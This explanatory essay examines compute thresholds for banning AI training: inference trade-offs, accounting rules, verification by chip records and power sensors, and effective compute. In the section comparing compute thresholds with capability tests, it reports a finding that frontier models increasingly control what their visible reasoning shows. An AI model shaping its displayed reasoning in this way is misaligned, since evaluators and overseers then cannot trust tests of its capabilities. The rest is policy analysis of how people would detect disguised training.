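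Newer models also did better on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed only 1.7 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts with the larger budget. Inference therefore adds to what training provides, but training still matters, because a weak model with a huge budget is still fairly weak.

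How far inference can replace training depends on the task. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones trained many AI players of the board game Hex and found that ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more computation during play. Developers can also make the reverse trade. If a similar ratio held for a dangerous task, a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP could match one trained with $10^{26}$ by using about fifteen times more inference. A threshold meant to keep capability below the $10^{26}$ level would then have to be set at $10^{25}$ FLOP. No one has established such a ratio for the tasks most relevant to a ban.

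Companies already make this choice for commercial reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a trade-off between pre-training, post-training and inference that for a time didn't favour larger pre-training runs. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. Part of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which counts towards a training total if the rules include it.

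The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that inference scaling could undermine governance based on training compute thresholds. When a company spends more on inference for customers, he argues, the model's capability depends on how much each user pays, so no fixed amount of training compute can represent it. A company can also spend more on inference internally, using the improved answers to train its next model and then repeating the process with that model. Ord considers the effects of this internal use harder to predict, because it might only continue the familiar pace of progress or might lead to rapid self-improvement.

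Ord also finds the cost of inference somewhat reassuring. A developer pays for pre-training once but pays for inference every time the model runs. If the first human-level systems needed enormous amounts of inference, nobody could run very many of them at first, and a thief who stole the parameters would still need a lot of hardware to use them. A limit on hardware would therefore restrict inference, which a limit on total training compute does not.

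### A filter or a ban?

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker calls existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, and writes that no government has justified choosing $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP over a larger or smaller number. Better data and training methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can do, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale. Some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below either threshold.

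Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But these examples compare parameter counts, not compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the $6 \cdot P \cdot D$ formula it took $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Falcon 180B took about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$, only five times as much, though it has more than twenty times the parameters. BLOOM was trained on so few tokens that it took about $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, less than Llama-3 8B. The examples therefore make compute look like a worse guide to capability than it is. Compute is still an imperfect guide, since Falcon used five times as much as Llama-3 8B and performed worse.

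Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index combining several measures of risk. A percentile could help an agency with limited staff decide which models to examine. It would make no sense as the threshold for a ban, because the 5% of models trained with the most compute would always be illegal, whether they were all harmless or all dangerous. If every developer doubled its compute, the threshold would double too.

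Heim and Koessler can accept much of this criticism, because they would use compute only to pick out models for closer examination. A false alarm then means some testing and paperwork for the company, and regulators can add other criteria or change the threshold. In a 2023 paper with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown, Heim also explained why the approach can still work even though small models catch up. Better algorithms help large developers too, so the largest runs tend to reach a new capability first. Governments then have some time to prepare before smaller developers reach it.

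This is a good argument for using compute as a filter, but most of it doesn't apply to a ban. If the ban works, nobody trains the large model that would have provided early warning of a dangerous capability. The first sign of that capability might then come from a small project just below the compute threshold.

In a 2024 paper on risk thresholds, Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that a developer should ideally make high-stakes decisions about whether to proceed by estimating the risk itself. Because such estimates are still unreliable, the three would rely mainly on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Compute is easier to measure than risk or capabilities but further removed from harm, and they too would use it only as a first filter.

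The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as its low line shows, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The argument is a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the chance that a run of a given size produces a catastrophe, $H$ the harm if it does, and $B$ the benefit of allowing the run. Forbidding it is the better choice when

$$p \cdot H > B$$

If $H$ is 10,000 times larger than $B$, a government should forbid the run once $p$ exceeds one in 10,000. It should therefore forbid even a run that is probably safe, unless the chance of danger is extremely small. A weak correlation between compute and danger supports a lower compute threshold, because it makes it harder to be sure that a small run is safe.

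The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the inputs. People who think extinction from AI is a real possibility will set $H$ so high that almost any $p$ justifies a ban. People who expect large benefits from medical and scientific models will set $B$ much higher, and they can reasonably add the risk that governments abuse their power over computing. The inequality also sets no lower limit on the threshold. Uncertainty about runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP justifies forbidding them, but there is some uncertainty about runs of $10^{23}$ and $10^{22}$ as well. Scher and colleagues stop the ban at $10^{24}$ and monitor the range below it, a choice that reflects a judgement about the burdens of a ban more than evidence about danger.

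The two sides also compare compute thresholds with different alternatives. Koessler and colleagues compare them with capability tests and conclude that the tests are better for important decisions. The institute believes such tests could come too late. If a partly trained model can be tested safely and reliably, the case for relying on compute alone is much weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows, which makes such tests harder to trust.

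### Is there a minimum?

A low compute threshold works only if dangerous AI needs more compute than the threshold allows. No one has proved that such a minimum exists, so people often look to the human brain, the one system known to have general intelligence.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. Carlsmith considered various methods, such as counting the signals that pass through synapses each second, and concluded that the answer probably lies between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, almost exactly the top speed of a single H100, was more likely than not to be enough.

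Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so the brain's "training compute" from birth to adulthood would be

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

with a range from $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$. The central figure happens to equal the strict line of Scher and colleagues. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization would take about 29 days to do the same amount of arithmetic.

This estimate is a weak basis for a forecast, because a baby's brain isn't a blank network. Evolution has already shaped its structure and instincts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, written for the same foundation, gave the lifetime estimate only a 5% weight. The report also estimated the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution at around $10^{41}$ FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude more than the lifetime estimate. With a range that wide, comparisons to the brain give little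 guidance on where to set a threshold. Today's models suggest that the evolutionary figure is far too high as a minimum, since they already do days of skilled software work after vastly less training.

Other evidence suggests that the minimum is low. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while developers train language models on trillions, so much more efficient learning methods must be possible. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects someone to find such methods eventually and thinks that human-level AI could then run on something like a single gaming chip. If Byrnes is right, no practical compute threshold would be low enough, and a ban would also have to restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

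But an efficient method may still take a lot of compute to find. Evolution's search took an enormous amount of computation, and human researchers learn which ideas work by running many experiments. Despite the low totals for individual Claude models, Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The research behind a model may therefore need a great deal of compute even if the final training run doesn't. That would be a reason to limit the hardware a developer controls rather than the compute used in any one run. Hardware limits would offer little protection once somebody had published the method, and none against a thief who had copied the finished parameters and didn't need to train anything.

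## What counts toward a training total, and who can check it?

Kaplan had to clarify that Anthropic's training totals include post-training, because many published totals don't. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds no agreed standard for measuring training compute and notes that estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the exact method hardly mattered, since the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. The method matters much more under a ban, because developers would probably size their runs to fall just below the limit, and a 20% difference in counting could then decide whether a run is legal.

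Three sets of counting rules are detailed enough to compare. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines FLOP and training runs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list what companies should include when they estimate a total under the AI Act. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules meant mainly to stop developers from gaming the count.

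| Kind of computation | Scher and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different number formats | 16-bit equivalents or raw operations, whichever is higher | Every operation counts the same | No specific rule |
| Repeating a calculation to save memory | Counts, since the rule covers operations done | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts, with a lower limit of its own | Counts | Counts |
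| Writing synthetic training text | Unclear | Counts if the text is private, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Failed runs and experiments | Each run has to stay under the limit by itself | Doesn't count if only people learn from it | Mostly counts |
| Training models that are later merged | Unclear | Counts | Counts, unless the models were free and open |
| Training a teacher model | Unclear | Doesn't count | Counts, unless the teacher was free and open |

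### Number formats and repeated arithmetic

An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers increasingly train with the shorter format. A rule that counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation would let them do twice as many before reaching the limit. Scher and colleagues prevent this by using either the raw number of operations or the number converted to 16-bit equivalents, whichever is higher. If their conversion is proportional to bit length, as in TPP, an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two. The European Commission counts every operation as one, which gives the same total for operations of up to 16 bits.

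The number format matters more to a monitor who works from the hardware. The 100,000 H100s from earlier sections, running for 29 days at 40% utilization, perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic but $2 \times 10^{26}$ in 8-bit, so a monitor who knows the chips, the days and the utilization but not the format can still be wrong by a factor of two.

Repeated arithmetic causes a smaller discrepancy. The backward pass of training uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which raises the total by a third, from $6 \cdot P \cdot D$ to $8 \cdot P \cdot D$. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "model FLOP", which are the unique operations, from "hardware FLOP",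 which include the repeats.

Leaving out repeated calculations makes sense when estimating capability, because the model learns nothing from them. But measurements of the chips' activity reflect hardware FLOP, which include the repeats, and the monitor would need the developer's code to know how much to subtract. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers could game the exclusion. An automatic trigger should probably count hardware FLOP, with a slightly higher threshold to compensate.

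### Post-training, generated text and failed experiments

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They also argued that fine-tuning compute would be impractical to measure, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Reinforcement learning has since weakened this argument, because a count of pre-training alone would miss whatever put o3 so far ahead of GPT-4o.

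Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what training is. The model writes many answers, and the developer may train on only the best of them. The European Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps 10, and says that all 100 count. If the same model writes the samples and then learns from them, and each sample has $T$ tokens, the arithmetic is

$$\underbrace{2P \cdot 100T}_{\text{writing}} + \underbrace{6P \cdot 10T}_{\text{learning}} = 260\,PT$$

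Counting only the learning gives $60\,PT$, less than a quarter of the total. The Commission's guidelines use both methods. For ordinary general-purpose models, training compute means only the computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a company also has to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. The computation a model uses to write text during that process therefore seems to count, but the computation used to generate a dataset beforehand seems not to, even though the two may be identical. A treaty would need to specify whether computation used to generate datasets counts.

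It is even harder to decide which experiments count. The Commission exempts compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed attempts at generating data. It is unclear whether this exemption applies when an AI system runs the experiment and learns the lesson. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, including discarded branches, but they consider basic research a gray area because it may benefit many models. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. Developers then wouldn't need to cut safety testing to save FLOP, but an auditor would have to judge the purpose of the work, because an automatic monitor can't determine it from chip data.

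### Distillation and merged models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Casper and colleagues use the term "distillation loophole" for leaving the teacher's training out of the student's total. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that served as a teacher.

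Casper and colleagues supported a draft of the Commission's guidelines that counted the computation used to train a teacher model. The final version leaves this out, but a company must count the much smaller amount the teacher uses to generate private training text.

This looks like a serious gap in a ban, but adding the teacher's total to the student's would ban too many models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP existed by mid-2025. If a student's total included its teacher's compute, any model trained on the output of one of these would be illegal from the start, however small. Ordinary web pages also contain a lot of AI-written text. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because companies may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

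The draft treaty has a better tool for handling distillation, a list of approved techniques. Training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP may use only techniques on the list, so the agency could leave distillation off it or allow distillation only from weak teachers. Inspectors would then have to find out whether a developer used distillation, which seems easier than deciding how many of the teacher's FLOP to count toward the student's total. The list doesn't cover smaller runs.

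A similar problem arises when a developer merges trained models by averaging their parameters, or starts from existing parameters. The European Commission includes the compute that trained those parameters in the total. It also treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, so renaming the model doesn't reset the count. Casper and colleagues exclude the compute used to train free, openly available models, partly because records of how people made them are unreliable. They suggest still counting the compute for models the developer itself released recently, perhaps within six months, since otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it with the count back at zero.

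That exemption would be far too generous under a ban, because anyone could download a model trained with several times $10^{24}$ FLOP and add almost $10^{24}$ more.

### The separate limit for models that already exist

Scher and colleagues therefore set a stricter limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP on post-training. They reason that governments can't stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, but can stop large modifications. They count any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 is a partial precedent. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would have made it a new covered model.

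The $10^{23}$ FLOP limit on further training may be too high. It would allow DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, to be trained further with 2.5% of its original compute, more than the 1% that Heim and Koessler considered usual. They also cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The draft's definitions apply the limit to each run and don't specify how to add up several runs on the same model.

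The limit is also harder to enforce through hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to break the rule on new models, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. Few developers would wait that long. Under the same assumptions, the cluster would reach $10^{23}$ FLOP, the limit for old models, in about 73 days, a delay many developers could accept.

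### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer trains a new model with 40 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. A larger private model, trained before the ban, generated some of those tokens. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the new model generates a trillion tokens and is trained on a quarter of them.

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, by the $6 \cdot P \cdot D$ formula | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
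| Repeating forward passes to save memory | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Writing text with the teacher | $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Writing text during reinforcement learning | $0.8 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Changing the parameters during reinforcement learning | $0.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Runs that the developer abandoned | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Training the teacher | $40 \times 10^{23}$ |

With a threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the model is legal if only pre-training counts. Under the European Commission's rules for systemic risk, the total is $1.02 \times 10^{24}$, just over the threshold. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, it is about $5.5 \times 10^{24}$, or $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ if the teacher model was free and open.

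Under the draft treaty, pre-training with the repeats comes to $9.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is legal. Reinforcement learning comes to $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP if the compute used to generate text during training counts, which exceeds the post-training limit. If that compute doesn't count, the total is $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and the whole project is legal. Whether the project is legal therefore depends on what "process" means in the definition of a training run.

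Honest mistakes add more uncertainty. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer whose true total is $1.02 \times 10^{24}$ could report $7.9 \times 10^{23}$ in good faith. That allowance is reasonable for a rule that leads to paperwork, but an automatic trigger would have to be set well below the real limit to allow for the same error.

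### Why the total is invisible from outside

An outsider can sometimes estimate how many chips a data center holds from its size and electricity use. This puts an upper bound on the computation done there but doesn't give the total for any one model. Over a month, 100,000 H100s could do one training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, a hundred runs of $10^{24}$, or only inference for customers. A single run can also use several sites. To check a declared total, a monitor needs some access to the chips, the records or the wiring. Finding undeclared facilities is a separate problem.

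Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit an itemized report, much like the table above, that shows the calculation and justifies every exemption so that an inspector can check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments that don't trust each other might do this checking.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

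The simplest method is what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what each chip did and when, and inspectors verify the entries. The data center has complied if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A lower threshold requires much more complete records of chip use. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP an hour in 16-bit arithmetic, so a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes 70 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours in a year. Inspectors could leave up to 8% of that time unexplained and still rule out a hidden run of that size within the year. To rule out a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which takes only 700,000 chip-hours, they would have to account for more than 99.9% of the time.

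A low threshold is therefore much harder to verify this way in a large data center. The problem gets worse over time because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume months later, so small gaps from different years can add up to one run.

Utilization is another source of error. If a developer says that its declared work ran inefficiently, inspectors may credit that work with more chip-hours than it needed. Baker and colleagues describe the option of assuming that all declared work ran efficiently, so that any excess time counts as unexplained. This prevents over-crediting but will also make some honest, inefficient developers look suspicious.

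Inspectors can begin bookkeeping with ordinary physical visits, serial numbers and cameras. They need stronger evidence to establish that the entries are true.

### Re-running samples of the work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check declared training runs. Chips occasionally log a snapshot of the model parameters they are working on. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, code and saved versions of the model. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read their logs, and re-run short stretches of the declared training to see whether they get the same results.

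Random sampling makes this affordable. Suppose a hidden run uses 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, enough to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 29 days. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

chance of picking at least one chip from the hidden run. Re-running 1% of a declared run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about seven hours.

This method needs more access than any other because inspectors have to see the training code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets and which a government may consider military secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running the work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order". The draft treaty avoids some of the difficulty by sending American and Chinese inspectors to the training site. The inspectors may examine code and data under supervision but may not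 remove storage devices, and both countries' inspectors must approve a run in writing before it starts.

Even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Inspectors must allow some deviation, but not enough to hide cheating. Current chips also lack logs that a hostile owner can't alter. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring hardware to take another two to five years to develop, though they think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. Until then, permanent inspectors would have to do much of the monitoring.

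### Telling training from inference

Inspectors could avoid examining trade secrets if they could recognize training from physical signals. During training, chips repeatedly calculate, exchange results and update the parameters, and their power use rises and falls in a distinctive pattern with each cycle.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify computing work by its power use if a government were determined to hide that work. Four studies from 2026 are more encouraging, but none tested real power data from a large cluster.

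Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use, to tell training from other work. With readings taken once a second, their software was 98.2% accurate across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads that the software had not seen before. A data center's owner controls the chips' software, so inspectors would need hardware that prevents the owner from falsifying the readings.

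A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200, a newer version of the H100. Their classifier identified training with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. The parameter update was especially easy to detect. Inspectors would need to attach the probe inside the server and protect it from tampering.

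Both methods rely on examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a monitor that uses a recording of permitted work on an H200 and flags anything that looks different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. But if the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. The test also used only one chip and a tiny model, with 168 million parameters.

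False alarms would be a bigger problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, far too many for an alarm to trigger anything automatically. A real training run involves many chips working in sync, so a monitor could wait until a large group of them raised alarms at the same time, but nobody has yet shown how well this works.

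One meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found failed at least 87% of the time over a full day, and in small-scale tests it required 93–267% more compute for the same result. These are good results for a sensor that could sit outside the owner's control, but the meter detects a regular cycle in power use, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it. The simulation also assumed one dominant job, and a run that used 1% of a data center's chips would be much harder to detect.

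Network traffic can also help show whether chips are training together, because chips in training exchange large updates, while a group of chips answering text questions sends out little more than the text. Inspectors could detect this difference by tapping the cables, without seeing any code, or they could physically limit how much data can leave each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider such a limit especially promising and think it would require only minor changes to existing technology.

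These sensors detect training but don't measure the total, so inspectors still have to work out how much took place and for which model. The sensors are therefore better suited to a rule that forbids all training in a given facility, where any confirmed detection is a violation, than to one that allows training up to $10^{24}$ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would be a problem under either rule. Much of its computation is inference, because the model has to generate text, so the sensors could correctly classify most of the chips in a forbidden project as doing permitted work.

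## Can a threshold be adjusted for better algorithms?

Even if inspectors could measure the total compute of every training run exactly, that total would become a worse guide to a model's capability each year as algorithms improve. A developer who stops just below $10^{24}$ FLOP every year will build a stronger model each time without breaking the rule.

A ban could deal with improvements in algorithms by measuring something closer to capability, by lowering the threshold over time, or by trying to prevent those improvements.

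### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts a training total $C$ for better algorithms:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \cdot E$$

The multiplier $E$ is how many times more compute a developer would have needed for the same performance with the older algorithms. If efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years $E = g^t$. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP three years after the reference date has an effective compute of $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP if efficiency triples each year, and $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP if it grows sixfold each year. Both rates come from published research, so two competent monitors could disagree about the same model's effective compute by a factor of eight.

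If the monitor uses one average multiplier for the whole field, a limit $L$ on effective compute is just a limit on ordinary compute that falls every year:

$$C \leq \frac{L}{g^t}$$

This is easy to apply, but it assumes every developer has average algorithms. A company with unusually good ones gets the same compute allowance as everyone else, even though it is the most likely to build something dangerous.

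The monitor could instead work out the multiplier for each model by measuring its performance and calculating how much compute the reference algorithms would have needed to match it. Suppose the reference is the DeepMind team's 2022 formula, under which $10^{26}$ FLOP gives a loss of about 1.80. A developer who reaches that loss with $10^{25}$ FLOP has a multiplier of ten, and one who reaches it with $10^{23}$ FLOP has a multiplier of 1,000, so both have an effective compute of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Because the compute actually used cancels out, effective compute measured this way is a test score converted into FLOP, which is why Heim and Koessler consider it only as good a guide to risk as the performance measure behind it.

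The conversion also magnifies small differences in loss. Near a loss of 1.80, a model whose loss is 0.01 (about half a percent) higher has more than 40% less effective compute by the same formula.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data could become more effective over time. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

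*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, puts the rate at about sixfold a year. It uses capability scores instead of loss. As Epoch AI explains the method, researchers combine the scores with data on training compute and estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. In simplified form,

$$\text{score} = a + b \log_{10} C + c \cdot t$$

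where $b$ is the number of points that ten times more compute adds, $c$ is the number of points that a year of better methods adds, and $a$ is a constant. To keep the score the same, compute must shrink by a factor of $10^{c/b}$ each year. If ten times more compute added 9 points and a year of better methods added 7, the factor would be $10^{7/9}$, or about six.

The paper describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Part of the difference may come from post-training, which improves benchmark scores but doesn't affect pre-training loss.

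Neither estimate is very reliable. The newest models have usually also been among the largest, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of compute. The compute figures are also often guesses. If public estimates for recent models are too high, as Kaplan says they have typically been for Claude, then better algorithms account for more of the improvement, and algorithmic progress is faster than estimated. Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

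*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, raised a deeper problem by showing that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. An estimate based on Ho's 2024 work suggested that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this gain, the researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency each had added. Together, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations described in the literature for less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain depended on scale. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM design that grows as developers use more compute. With this included, the researchers could explain a gain of about 6,930-fold for the largest models.

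If that is right, no single multiplier applies to every model. For example, if an innovation's benefit grows with the fourth root of compute and is 100-fold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, it is about 32-fold at $10^{24}$ and tenfold at $10^{22}$. A low compute threshold that is lowered in line with the average gain for frontier models would therefore fall faster than it needs to.

This is good news for bans with low thresholds, but it's easy to overstate. Gundlach and colleagues studied innovations up to 2023, mostly in architecture and pre-training. Distillation works differently, because it transfers a large model's abilities to a small one.

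### A line that keeps falling

The table shows how long a threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take to fall to each lower value if it tracked a constant level of capability. The last column gives the time a single H100 would need to reach each value at 40% utilization.

| Line | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year | One H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | Now | Now | 80 years |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 8 years |
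| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 293 days |
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 29 days |
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3 days |

The third row, for example, comes from dividing the logarithm of the required reduction by the logarithm of the annual rate:

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \qquad \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 6} \approx 2.6$$

If the strict threshold were lowered to $10^{22}$ FLOP, it would equal the monitored threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, could do that much training in about a week. The cluster limit would therefore have to shrink too. If it shrank by a factor of three each year, it would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after about two and a half years. Inspectors would have to look for ever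 smaller installations, which are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they don't think governments should monitor those even if they could.

One commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explanation of these thresholds thinks that $10^{20}$ FLOP may already be enough for superintelligence. The commenter argues that a limit that low would be so impractical to enforce that no plan should depend on it. That argument seems right even if the guess about superintelligence is wrong.

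### How companies have used effective compute

AI companies used effective compute in their own safety policies before anyone seriously proposed it for a ban. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities after a fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Reaching these thresholds led only to more testing, so an error in measuring effective compute meant extra work for the company or a delay in finding a problem.

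The meaning of the multiples soon became unclear. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic also said the new model hadn't reached the fourfold threshold. Outsiders wondered how a model could improve so much without triggering the tests, and they disagreed about how Anthropic was counting.

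Some took effective compute to mean actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the architecture. Others took it to mean the compute that a well-proportioned reference model would need for the same performance. The two can differ a lot, because companies often train a small model on far more data than is efficient, to make it cheaper to run. For example, a model with $N$ parameters and $20N$ tokens requires $120N^2$ FLOP by the $6 \cdot P \cdot D$ formula. A model with a third of the parameters and nine times the tokens requires $360N^2$ FLOP and performs about equally well. The second model's effective compute is three times the first's under the first definition, but about the same under the second.

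The first definition also misses a large improvement made in smaller steps. If the developer next trains a model with $3N$ parameters on $60N$ tokens, training takes $1{,}080N^2$ FLOP, again three times the previous total. Neither new model reaches the fourfold threshold when compared only with its predecessor, although the last one used nine times as much compute as the first. Comparing each model with the last one that went through full testing would fix this particular problem.

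Both companies have since changed their approach. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 replaced the twofold rule with broader categories, such as new frontier models and unexpectedly capable updates. Anthropic started using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in its evaluations with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic fitted a trend to its earlier models, whose best score rose by about 13.6 points a year, and found Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line. This comparison helps show when progress has sped up, but a company can make it only for a finished model, which is too late for a ban.

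### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's proposal for common limits wouldn't need a multiplier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would base them on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity is calculated from the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Pachocki reasons that pre-training produces a compressor for text, since predictable text takes less space to store, and that the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the resulting intelligence. Companies wouldn't cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

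新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists some of the values OpenAI released: 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. These must be losses, because perplexity can't be below one. OpenAI's chart has only a question mark between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities would appear there and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

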